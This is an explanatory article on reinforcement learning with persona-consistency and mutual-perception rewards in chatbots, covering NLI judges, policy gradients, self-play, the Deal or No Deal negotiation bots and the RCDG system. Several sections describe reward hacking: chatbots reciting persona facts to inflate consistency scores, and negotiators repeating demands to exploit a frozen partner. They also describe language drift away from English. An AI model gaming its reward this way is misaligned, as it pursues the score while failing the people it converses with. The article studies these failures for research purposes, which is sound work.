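# Reinforcement learning with persona-consistency and mutual-perception rewards in dialogue systems

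## Why researchers rewarded chatbots for keeping to a persona

A persona-based dialogue system is a chatbot that speaks in the character of a particular person. The persona is a few short sentences describing that person, such as "I have two dogs", and each sentence is called a persona fact. These chatbots learn mainly by imitating recorded conversations between people. Between 2016 and 2023, several research groups added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes its own replies, an automatic judge gives each reply or conversation a score called the reward, and training makes the well-rewarded replies more likely. Some groups rewarded replies that agreed with the persona. Others rewarded conversations in which both speakers revealed who they were, which they called mutual persona perception.

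A chatbot trained only by imitation is prone to contradicting its persona. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020) give a typical example in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*. The persona describes a car salesman who hates his job and plans to divorce, and one of its five facts reads "i'm 40 years old". When a stranger asks whether he wants to be friends, the chatbot replies that it would love to and adds "i'm 50 years old". The reply is fluent and suits the question, but it contradicts the age the model had just been given. Older chatbots, which had no persona to follow, were also inconsistent. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) reports one that gave different answers to different questions about its age.

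### What imitation leaves out

The salesman chatbot had gone through supervised training, also called likelihood training. This method takes a conversation in which a human wrote the reply $w_1, \dots, w_T$ and adjusts the model to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $s$ for the persona and the conversation so far, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives the next word. The formula uses only the probability of the word the human wrote. Suppose the human wrote "40" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.3. The loss at that point is $-\log 0.3$, about 1.2, whether the rest of the probability is on "forty", which means the same thing, or on "50".

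Mesgar and colleagues mainly object that the supervised training loss penalizes contradicting the persona much as it penalizes choosing the wrong synonym. They suspect that the model learned to say it is 50 because many speakers in the training data say so. Supervised training still encourages some consistency, since human replies mostly agree with the persona and a model that imitates them well will mostly agree with it too.

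Likelihood training has two further weaknesses. During training the model always continues a human's words, but in use it continues its own, so early mistakes can compound. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) discuss this problem, called exposure bias, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Likelihood training also favours replies that fit almost anything. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) asked a model trained on film subtitles how old it was, and it ranked "I don't know" above every actual age.

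### PersonaChat and what the model reads

Nearly all the persona experiments use PersonaChat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) presented in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. One set of crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of about five sentences each. The researchers then paired other workers at random and gave each a persona to play. These workers tried to get to know their partners, whose personas they could not see, and produced 10,907 conversations containing 162,064 utterances. In an early trial the workers talked about themselves too much, so the researchers told them to ask questions as well as answer them. The researchers also commissioned a "revised" version of every persona, changing "I am on a diet now" to "I need to lose weight", for example, so that a model could not succeed merely by matching words.

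*TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used model that writes its replies one word at a time. The program gives the model the speaker's four to six persona facts joined to the last three to five utterances, and labels each word as belonging to the persona, the first speaker or the second. Mesgar and colleagues' salesman example came from this model.

Giving a chatbot a persona as input was not enough to keep it consistent. Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with several models and rate their consistency from 1 to 5. A model that generated replies word by word averaged 2.98 without a persona and 3.14 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance with a hundred conversations each. Human partners averaged 4.36.

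### Scoring a reply against a persona fact

A training program has to detect contradictions before it can penalise them. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applied NLI to personas by pairing a persona fact with an utterance. For the salesman, one pair is "i'm 40 years old" and the chatbot's whole reply. A classifier takes each pair and returns three probabilities that add up to 1, one for each label. A persona of five facts yields five pairs, and the systems differ in how they combine the results into one score.

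Welleck and colleagues built a dataset, Dialogue NLI, to train the classifier. Crowdworkers reduced each persona fact to a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). A program attached the same triples to matching utterances. Two sentences with the same triple count as entailment. Rules produce contradictions by changing the relation (liking to disliking), the value (short to tall) or a number (three sisters to four). "Contradiction" is broader here than in logic. For example, "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor" count as a contradiction because one persona is unlikely to say both. The training set has 310,110 pairs.

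Their best classifier labelled 88.2% of the test pairs correctly, and 92.5% of those whose labels further annotators had confirmed. Another classifier, trained on sentence pairs about image captions, got only 47% of the confirmed pairs right. So the classifier used as a judge has to be trained on the right kind of text, and even then it errs on roughly one pair in ten. People also wrote the sentences in those pairs. A chatbot in the middle of reinforcement learning may produce quite different sentences, and the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the classifier would judge them.

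Such a classifier can be used without retraining the chatbot. Welleck and colleagues had a chatbot rank candidate replies, then lowered the scores of those the classifier flagged as contradictory. On test items about possessions, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. But the method works only when there is a list of replies to choose from, and it doesn't make the chatbot itself less prone to contradiction.

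### From a score to a training signal

The classifier's score cannot simply be added to the supervised loss, because of how supervised training works. It computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This is possible because the human reply stays fixed while its probability varies smoothly with $\theta$. But an NLI score is computed from a finished reply. The score of the human's reply is fixed whatever the model does. To score the model's own reply, the program must first pick actual words. If a small change in $\theta$ lowers the probability of "50" from 0.500 to 0.499, the program will very probably pick the same word, so the score does not change and training has no slope to follow. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, give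 this difficulty as their reason for turning to reinforcement learning.

What does vary smoothly is the average reward over all the replies the model might give. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is now a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply $r$ a probability, and the aim is to raise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{r} p_\theta(r \mid s)\, R(r, s)$$

where $R$ is the reward. Nobody can compute this sum directly: with 10,000 words to choose from, there are $10^{40}$ possible replies of ten words. But since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, the gradient of the sum is itself an average over replies:

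$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta}\big[\, (R(r,s) - b)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid s) \,\big]$$

In the policy gradient method, the program samples a reply, obtains its reward, and subtracts a reference level $b$. It then raises the probability of the reply if the difference is positive and lowers it if the difference is negative. Any program that returns a number can supply the reward.

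Suppose the salesman chatbot has written "i am" and only three words can follow: "40", "50" and "forty". It samples two replies. The one with "40" gets a reward of 0.7 and the one with "50" gets −0.5. Subtracting the reference level of 0.1 gives differences of +0.6 and −0.6. Each sampled reply shifts the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The chosen word's score moves by the difference times $(1 - p)$, and every other word's score moves by the difference times $-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the word whose score is moving.

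| Next word | Probability before | Shift from the "40" reply | Shift from the "50" reply | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | +0.48 | +0.12 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.29 |
| forty | 0.30 | −0.18 | +0.18 | 0.32 |

Subtracting the reference level, or baseline, $b$ reduces noise. If we add 1 to both rewards, so that they become 1.7 and 0.5, and leave out $b$, training also makes the contradictory reply more likely whenever it is sampled. Over very many samples this evens out, because the better reply gets a stronger push, but training programs often draw only one sample per conversation. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give a short proof that subtracting $b$ does not change the average gradient, provided $b$ does not depend on the sampled reply. The extra term is $b$ times the gradient of the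 sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. They set $b$ to the reward of the output the model produces when it always picks the most likely word. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *You Impress Me*, use the mean reward of the current batch.

A single baseline still gives every word in a reply the same weight. In the salesman's reply, "i'd love to be friends" gets the same negative weight as "50". A critic lets the reference level change from word to word. It is a second predictor, trained alongside the policy, that estimates after each word what reward the reply will earn. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) replace the observed reward with the critic's estimates. The resulting gradient is biased, because the critic is still learning and often wrong, but it is much less noisy.

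Reinforcement learning cannot train these chatbots from scratch, because a model with random parameters almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain policy-gradient training to converge in a reasonable time on any of their three text tasks. Researchers therefore train the model with supervised learning first, then adjust it with reinforcement learning.

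### High rewards for unwanted behaviour

Training with a policy gradient reinforces any behaviour that earns a high $R$, even if it earns that score for the wrong reason. Getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want is called reward hacking. For example, Mesgar and colleagues point out that a chatbot can maximise their persona-consistency score by repeating its persona facts and ignoring the other speaker. A milder form is persona over-expression, in which the chatbot talks about its own persona whatever its partner has said.

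Degenerate output is repetitive, ungrammatical or irrelevant text from a model that training has damaged. It differs from reward hacking, though the two often occur together. A chatbot that answers every question with a fluent and accurate remark about the dogs in its persona is hacking the reward. Unstable training can also ruin a model's sentences without earning it any reward. Telling the two failures apart requires checking the reward figures and reading the replies.

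Ranzato and colleagues had already measured a related effect in 2015, on a program that writes headlines. They trained it by policy gradient on ROUGE, a score that counts how many of the reference text's word pairs appear in the output. Its ROUGE score rose, but its score on BLEU, another word-overlap measure, fell to 5.80 from the 8.16 it had reached with supervised training alone. If two such similar scores can move in opposite directions, a consistency score can surely rise while the quality of the conversation falls. Designers of persona systems tried to prevent this by adding further terms to the reward, mixing in supervised training, or penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point.

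### How the experiments measured success

Three of the usual metrics come from ConvAI2, a 2018 competition on PersonaChat that Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*. Papers such as *MoCoRP* (2025) and *PsyAgent* (2026) still report all three.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the human's reply. It is $\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_i \log p(w_i)\big)$ over the reply's $m$ words, and a perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step. Wolf and colleagues won the competition's automatic round with 16.28. Reinforcement learning is meant to move probability away from what humans wrote, so a small rise in perplexity is not a concern, but a large one suggests that training has damaged the model.

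F1 measures the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the human's. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the chatbot's words that occur in the human reply) and recall (the share of the human's words that occur in the chatbot's). F1 is a poor guide to consistency. If the human wrote "i am 40 years old", the reply "i am 50 years old" scores 80%, and "forty, and you?" scores zero. Dinan and colleagues found that a chatbot that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6%, beating the competition's winner, which scored 19.5%.

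Hits@1 is how often a model picks the human's reply from a list that also contains 19 random replies from other conversations. Guessing would score 5%, and Wolf and colleagues' model scored 80.7%. Most models did worse when Dinan and colleagues added the partner's last message to the list, which suggests that they had been relying on words shared with the conversation.

The last common metric, distinct-n, measures variety. Li and colleagues define distinct-1 as the number of different words divided by the total number of words generated, and distinct-2 as the number of different two-word sequences divided by the same total. A chatbot that keeps repeating itself scores low, but one that strings words together at random would score high, so the score is informative only alongside a measure of fluency.

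None of these four numbers measures whether a reply contradicts the persona. The persona experiments measure this with human raters or an NLI classifier, which is sometimes the same classifier that supplied the reward.

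## Forerunners: two programs talking to each other for a reward, 2016 to 2019

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, rewarded a chatbot for keeping a conversation going before anyone had rewarded one for keeping to a persona. They had let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, and the copies soon got stuck, repeatedly answering "See you later" with "See you later". Each reply is reasonable on its own, so scoring one reply at a time will not reveal the problem. They therefore trained the chatbot on whole conversations between two copies of it, a method called self-play.

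Their chatbot had no persona. It learned from about 80 million pairs of film-subtitle lines and based each reply on only the last two turns.

### Three hand-written rewards

Li and colleagues gave each utterance a weighted sum of three sub-rewards. The one for ease of answering penalises utterances that invite a dull reply. The authors wrote out a list $S$ of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used a fixed supervised model to estimate how likely each was to follow the new utterance $a$:

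$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p_{\text{sup}}(s \mid a)$$

$N_S$ is the number of dull replies and $N_s$ is the number of words in reply $s$. If the supervised model gives every word of the dull replies a probability of 0.1, $r_1$ is 2.3, and if the probability is 0.01, $r_1$ is 4.6.

The sub-reward for information flow discourages a speaker from repeating itself. It compares the vectors $h$ by which the model represents two successive turns of the same speaker:

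$$r_2 = -\log\cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

Two identical turns have a cosine of 1 and earn nothing. A cosine of 0.5 earns 0.69.

A chatbot could do well on both of these with nonsense, since nonsense may be unlike the previous turn and may not resemble anything that people answer with "I have no idea". The sub-reward for semantic coherence is there to prevent this:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p_{\text{sup}}(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\text{back}}(q_i \mid a)$$

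Its left-hand term is the probability of the reply given the last two turns, $p_i$ and $q_i$. The right-hand term comes from a model trained in reverse, to predict the previous message from the reply. "I don't know" scores low on this term because it could follow almost any message, which makes the previous one hard to predict. The full reward was $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$.

Training began with supervised learning, followed by policy gradient on the coherence score alone, and then self-play. In self-play, one copy of the program received an opening line from the subtitles, and the two copies then took turns replying. Training weighted every utterance by the total reward of the conversation, so that its weight also reflected the turns it led to. Conversations began at two turns and grew to at most five. With five candidate replies at each turn, five turns allow 3,125 different conversations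 from one opening.

### Longer conversations, and a loop

To find out what self-play had added, Li and colleagues compared the finished chatbot with the version trained for coherence only. Three crowdworkers judged each pair.

| What the judges compared | Self-play better | Self-play worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies: overall quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies: which is easier to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
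| Simulated five-turn conversations: overall quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Judges compared 500 pairs of single replies and 200 pairs of conversations. Self-play hardly improved the replies but greatly improved the conversations, as the researchers had hoped. However, the conversations were between two copies of a program, and nobody had talked to the chatbot.

The average simulated conversation also grew from 3.40 turns to 4.48. A conversation counted as over when a speaker gave one of eight dull replies, or when two successive turns by one speaker shared more than 80% of their words. $r_1$ and $r_2$ penalise nearly the same things, so the longer conversations mainly confirm that training raised the reward.

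The trained chatbot often ended its turn with a question. When asked its age, it answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?", and when asked for its full name, it answered only "What's yours?" Questions tend to score well under the reward because people seldom answer a direct question with one of the listed dull replies. The second answer would be a concern in a persona system because it keeps the conversation moving but reveals nothing about the speaker.

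Some conversations still went in circles. In one example from the paper, a speaker asks for a name and hears "Daniel", then asks for an age and hears "Twelve. What's your name?" The first speaker is also called Daniel and is also twelve, and the two keep exchanging these facts. Neither speaker repeats their own previous turn, so the penalty in $r_2$ never applies. The paper attributes the loop to the chatbot's short memory. A model that reads only the last two turns and always picks its best-scoring reply has to continue the same way whenever those two turns recur.

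Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that ideally people would supply the reward. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), adds that using people would be expensive and hard to scale. Its next chapter replaces the hand-written formulas with a classifier that learns to tell human conversations from generated ones, and rewards the chatbot when the classifier labels its output as human.

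### Negotiation, and language that drifts from English

Li and colleagues based half of their reward on whether the chatbot's English was plausible, whereas Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, based theirs only on the outcome of a negotiation. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, adding up to 10, and after chatting, each enters the deal they think they have made. If the entries match, each player's reward is the value of the items they receive. Otherwise both get zero. The models first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then practised in self-play.

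When the researchers updated both speakers, the language stopped being English. Lewis's slides on the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, show one speaker producing "balls have zero to me to me to me" and continuing this way to the end of its turn. Newspapers later turned this into a story about Facebook shutting down programs that had invented a secret language. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* traces the story to an article that reported only that the researchers had decided to require plain English, because they wanted programs that could talk to people.

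Researchers now call this language drift. The reward depends only on the deal, so a model is not penalized for departing from English as long as the other model responds usefully. If both models are learning, each can also adapt to the other's oddities. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes speakers and listeners developing pair-specific habits that people do not share. Facebook's announcement of the work, *Deal or no deal*, also attributes the change to the models developing their own language for negotiating. It is unclear from the printed sample whether "to me to me" carried any information or was degenerate output.

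To keep the learning model's language from drifting away from English, Lewis and colleagues froze its negotiating partner, which therefore still used English, and made one supervised update after every four reinforcement learning updates. This largely preserved the model's English in the negotiation game, where perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. P2 Bot, the 2020 persona system by Liu and colleagues, also pairs a learning speaker with a frozen one.

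But a model can learn to exploit a frozen partner's fixed weaknesses. The trained model averaged 7.1 points against its frozen partner, which averaged 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0, slightly worse than the 4.7 averaged by a model that had only imitated humans. It reached a deal in 67% of its negotiations with people, compared with 76% for the imitating model. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their reward-driven models tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The simulated partner often gave in, whereas people preferred to walk away with nothing. This is reward hacking, even though the English is fluent, and neither remedy was designed to stop it.

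*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) tried a different approach to the language problem. Its model first plans a message by choosing one of 50 learned codes, each standing roughly for a kind of proposal, and a separate part then puts the plan into words. Reinforcement learning changed only the choice of plan, which raised the reward with little loss in the model's ability to predict human messages. Training every parameter on the same reward could also reach high rewards, but it made the model much worse at predicting those messages. When only the choice of plan was trained, the model repeated a message in 1% of its conversations, against 12% when all parameters were trained with supervised updates mixed in.

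People who negotiated with the models noticed less of a difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the language of the plan-based model 3.68 before reinforcement learning and 3.60 after it. Their rating for an older word-by-word model fell from 3.56 to 3.52. Perhaps the supervised updates had prevented most of the damage that a human partner would notice.

Choosing plans also makes the learning problem smaller. In a conversation of eight ten-word turns, a model that chooses one plan per turn has to divide credit for the reward among eight decisions, rather than the 80 it would have if every word were a decision. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) gives this as a second reason for leaving the word generator unchanged, and reports better results than word-level training in both the negotiation game and a dataset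 of tourist enquiries and bookings.

Others left the generator trainable and constrained its output. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) set up translation as a game between two models. They found that the models communicated best with both a constraint that kept the messages grammatical and one that tied their meaning to images.

Both problems persist in large language models. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, repeated the negotiation game with such models. Self-play multiplied the models' scores by 14 to 17 when they played each other, but by only 2.5 to 6 when they played people. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that supervised training limits how far a model's written reasoning can drift from human language, but rewarding only correct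 final answers does not.

### Rewarding what both speakers reveal

Bao, He and colleagues (2019), at the Chinese company Baidu, brought self-play to PersonaChat in *Know More about Each Other*. They wanted both speakers to learn more about each other over a conversation. At each turn their model picks one persona fact, and a word generator writes a reply from that fact and the partner's last utterance. The model bases its choice partly on the partner's last utterance, to keep the fact relevant, and partly on the earlier conversation, to keep it new.

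Their reward for informativeness keeps a running record of the facts. After each utterance $u_t$, the program fills in an activation vector $a_t$ with one entry per fact: 1 if the utterance expresses the fact, 0 if not. It decides this by matching keywords. A coverage vector $v_t$ records which facts have come up so far, and an entry that has turned to 1 stays at 1. The repetition vector picks out facts that the current utterance expresses and an earlier one had already covered:

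$$d_t = \min(a_t, v_{t-1})$$

The minimum applies entry by entry. At the end of a conversation of $T$ turns, the informativeness reward is

$$r_I = \text{mean}(v_T) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{mean}(d_t)$$

Suppose there are five facts, and four utterances express three of them, one of them twice:

| Turn | Fact expressed | Coverage $v_t$ | Repetition $d_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | has two dogs | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
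| 2 | is a lawyer | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | has two dogs | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | likes to ski | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Coverage averages 3/5 and the one repetition subtracts 1/5, so $r_I = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. The reward would have been the same if the speakers had never mentioned the dogs, and a third mention would have made it lower. This rule is much stricter than Li and colleagues' $r_2$, which compares only neighbouring turns, and it would have penalised the two Daniels as soon as they started repeating themselves.

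The rule has a gap, because a speaker who recited all five facts in one utterance and never returned to them would earn the maximum $r_I$ of 1. Repeating a word many times within an utterance doesn't lower $r_I$ either, since $a_t$ records only whether the fact came up. Bao and colleagues add a coherence score between 0 and 1 for each utterance, which a neural network computes by comparing the utterance with the conversation and the personas. The total reward is the sum of these scores plus $r_I$.

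### Training only the choice of fact

The probability of a reply is the probability of choosing its fact times the probability of the generator's words given that fact. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the policy gradient splits in two:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(z_t \mid c_t) + \nabla_\theta \log p(u_t \mid z_t, u_{t-1})\big]\,(R - b)$$

Here $z_t$ is the chosen fact, $c_t$ the conversation so far, $R$ the reward for the whole conversation and $b$ the average reward of 16 sampled conversations. Bao and colleagues kept only the left-hand term, so reinforcement learning changed only which fact the model gave the generator. The generator itself stayed as supervised training had left it, because training it on the reward might spoil its language, a risk for which they cite both negotiation papers.

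Freezing the generator also makes the gap in $r_I$ hard to exploit. The policy can pass the generator only one fact per turn, and a generator trained on human replies is unlikely to expand that fact into a list of the whole persona.

Bao and colleagues compared their system with KG-Net, a supervised model that also selects persona facts, and with a version of Li and colleagues' method that they built on KG-Net. They measured knowledge F1, which works like the F1 described earlier but compares the content words of the generated conversation with those of the personas. For each of these two systems, crowdworkers compared 100 pairs of eight-turn simulated conversations, with three workers voting on each pair.

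| System | Knowledge F1 | Distinct-2 | Overall preference: Bao / this system / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Net | 0.169 | 0.092 | 65 / 17 / 18 |
| Li-style method on KG-Net | 0.094 | 0.049 | 79 / 12 / 9 |
| Bao and colleagues | 0.205 | 0.097 | – |

Knowledge F1 is close to the keyword matching in the reward, so a gain on it is unsurprising. The human judgements matter more. Workers preferred the new system to KG-Net for covering more facts (58 to 16), and also for repeating less (47 to 10) and being more coherent (52 to 15). As in Li and colleagues' study, though, both speakers in these conversations were programs.

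In one failed conversation from the Li-style system, a speaker with the persona fact "i want to be a chef" says twice that it is a chef. A few turns later it produces "i am a chef" followed by the word "chef" about a dozen times, and its partner replies that this sounds interesting. Bao and colleagues suggest that training the generator by reinforcement learning might have caused the failure.

The comparison cannot establish that freezing the generator made the difference, because the two systems also have different rewards. Li and colleagues' reward has no term for expressing persona facts, which may be why knowledge F1 fell from 0.169 to 0.094. The reward is a less likely explanation for the garbled language, since half of the original reward was for coherence. But Li and colleagues had also trained their generator, and its distinct-2, a measure of variety, rose from 0.031 to 0.041. In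 Baidu's version it fell from 0.092 to 0.049. Training the generator therefore does not always reduce variety, and the choice of data or settings may have contributed to the fall. To isolate the effect of freezing, one would have to train the generator on Bao and colleagues' own reward, and they report no such run. Yarats and Lewis's comparison is better evidence for freezing because it holds the reward constant, although it comes from a game with a tiny vocabulary.

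The results support the claim that reinforcement learning on a persona chatbot's choice of facts alone can improve the chatbot. They provide much less evidence about whether it tells the truth about its persona. Keyword matching would count "i am not scared of dogs" as expressing the fact "i am scared of dogs". The coherence network takes the persona into account, but it measures how closely two texts are related, and a contradiction is closely related to the sentence it contradicts. In the sample conversation from Bao and colleagues' own system, the speaker whose persona is single and wants to be a chef says she is a stay-at-home mom.

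## An entailment classifier as the reward: Song and colleagues, 2020

In Bao and colleagues' system, a speaker could contradict her persona without losing any reward. Song and colleagues, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, used an NLI classifier to penalize such contradictions. They named their system RCDG, for "Reinforcement Learning based Consistent Dialogue Generation". They say they were the first to use NLI to train a chatbot that writes its own replies.

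### One generator and two judges

RCDG's generator, which writes the replies, is a recurrent network: it processes text one word at a time and updates a running summary of what it has read or written. It reads the persona facts followed by the partner's last message. Its training began with supervised learning on two million pairs of film-subtitle lines and on PersonaChat.

Two classifiers then judge its replies. The naturalness judge estimates the probability that a human wrote the reply, and that probability is the sub-reward $R_1$. The consistency judge is an NLI classifier trained on Dialogue NLI. It compares the reply with each persona fact in turn and returns an entailment probability $E_i$ and a contradiction probability $C_i$ for fact $i$. The second sub-reward uses only the highest of each:

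$$R_2 = \max_i E_i - \max_j C_j$$

The full reward is

$$R = 0.4\,R_1 + 0.6\,R_2$$

Take the car salesman again, who is 40 and hates his job. Suppose the naturalness judge gives every reply below a probability of 0.8. With made-up but plausible NLI probabilities, the rewards are:

| Reply | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | $R_2$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i am 40 years old" | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
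| "what do you do for fun?" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "i am 40 and i love my job" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "i'm 50 years old" | 0.03 | 0.95 | −0.92 | −0.23 |

Because the formula takes the maximum, a reply that states all five facts earns no more than a reply that states one. A single contradiction also counts in full, no matter how many facts the reply does not address. The third row shows the weakness of taking the maximum, since a reply with one true statement and one false one earns as much as a harmless question. Mesgar and colleagues later averaged over the facts instead.

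A bigger gap is that neither judge receives the partner's message. The consistency judge takes only the reply and the persona as input, and the naturalness judge takes only the reply, because Song and colleagues found that adding the message barely improved its accuracy. So "i am 40 years old" earns 0.87 whether the partner asked about age or about music. Only supervised training teaches the generator to answer what its partner said, and Mesgar and colleagues criticise RCDG for not rewarding replies that stay on topic.

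### Why only one judge keeps learning

As training changes the generator, it starts to write sentences unlike any the judges were trained on. Song and colleagues could keep the naturalness judge up to date because its training labels came automatically from each reply's source, human for PersonaChat and machine-made for the generator. They therefore alternated between training the generator to pass as human and training the judge to tell its replies from human ones.

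This is adversarial training. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had combined it with policy gradient to generate poems, speeches and music, and *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the combination to chatbots.

A judge that keeps learning can penalise overuse as well as bad English. If it trains on equal numbers of human and generated replies, the best estimate it can give for a reply $y$ is

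$$R_1(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y) + p_{\text{generator}}(y)}$$

If "i have two dogs" makes up 1 in 1,000 human replies but 9 in 1,000 of the generator's, the ideal judge gives it a score of 0.1, even though nothing is wrong with the sentence. A real judge only approximates this score, but the formula suggests how a naturalness reward could discourage a chatbot from overusing a few lines.

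No such shortcut exists for the consistency judge. Knowing who wrote a reply does not reveal its NLI label, since a human reply may be unrelated to the persona and a generated one may follow from it. Someone would have to label each new reply by hand, so Song and colleagues did not update this judge after its initial training. If the generator produces a phrase that the judge wrongly classifies as entailment, the phrase keeps receiving a high $R_2$ until training ends. The naturalness judge can reduce the phrase's overall reward, but only if the phrase sounds odd or appears too often.

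### Spreading the reward over words

Both judges can score only a finished reply, so plain policy gradient would give every word in it the same weight. RCDG therefore uses rollouts, as Yu and colleagues did. After each word, the program finishes the reply several times, has the judges score every finished version, and takes the average as the value of the words so far. When the salesman has written "i am", some completions will agree with his persona and others will not, so the average is in the middle. Once he has written "i am 50 years", nearly every completion contradicts the age fact and the average drops. Bahdanau and colleagues' method uses a critic to predict these averages instead of measuring them by trial.

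Rollouts are slow. With five per word, scoring a twenty-word reply requires generating a hundred complete replies. In their 2017 paper, Li and colleagues needed about a minute to process a batch of 128 examples on one graphics processor, and they ended up dividing the work among eight.

RCDG also uses five rollouts, but so few could be nearly identical. Song and colleagues therefore start each completion with a different word, using the five most probable under the generator, and sample the rest of each reply as usual. This makes the completions more varied but introduces some bias, because each counts for a fifth of the average even if the generator would produce one of the five words nine times out of ten.

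### Why reward updates alone were unstable

Song and colleagues report that training the generator only on these rewards was unstable. They give no figures, but they cite Li and colleagues' 2017 paper, which describes the same problem more fully. There, perplexity rose sharply after a few hours, even though the generator had started from a supervised model.

Li and colleagues explain that training breaks down after the generator happens to get worse for a few batches. The judge then easily recognises its replies and gives them all low scores. These scores indicate that the replies are bad, but not what a good one would look like, and the generator is very unlikely to produce a good one by random sampling. Training therefore has no better reply to reinforce.

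They addressed this by following each reward update with a supervised update on the human reply, which amounts to giving that reply a reward of 1. They also tried a version in which the generator learns from the human reply only if the judge scores it above the baseline. RCDG uses the ordinary supervised update. *Are You Talking to Me?* (2017), which applies an adversarial reward to conversations about images, also found it important to keep feeding the generator human replies.

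Lewis and colleagues mixed in supervised updates to stop their negotiators' English from drifting. In adversarial training, such updates also show the generator good replies that it would almost never sample. The breakdown that Li and colleagues describe is not reward hacking, because the reward falls as the generator's language degenerates.

Another possible cause is that RCDG's published gradient formula has no baseline, which would make the training signal noisier than necessary.

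### The consistency reward with and without the naturalness judge

Song and colleagues trained versions of the system with one judge, both or neither to see what each judge contributed. They also compared two consistency judges. The stronger was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, which they trained further on Dialogue NLI. The weaker was a small recurrent classifier.

| Version | Perplexity | Relevance | Distinct-2 | Entailed | Contradicted |
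|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised generator | 34.5 | 63.8 | 823 | 13.23% | 12.08% |
| + naturalness judge | 32.3 | 64.8 | 1078 | 14.01% | 11.32% |
| + small NLI judge | 40.9 | 60.3 | 639 | 16.98% | 7.52% |
| + BERT NLI judge | 41.3 | 59.9 | 517 | 17.13% | 7.19% |
| + naturalness and small NLI judges | 30.2 | 66.7 | 1289 | 18.71% | 5.93% |
| + naturalness and BERT NLI judges | 29.9 | 66.9 | 1275 | 19.07% | 5.56% |

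Relevance compares the average word vector of the generated reply with that of the human reply. Distinct-2 is in ten-thousandths, so 823 means 0.0823. The last two columns show the share of replies that entail or contradict the persona, according to another NLI classifier.

Training with the BERT consistency reward alone made the generator more consistent but worse at conversation. Contradictions fell by two fifths, but perplexity rose by a fifth, the variety of word pairs fell by more than a third, and the replies became less like the human ones. Nobody rated this version by hand, so the evidence for the drop in quality comes only from these three automatic measures, though all three got worse.

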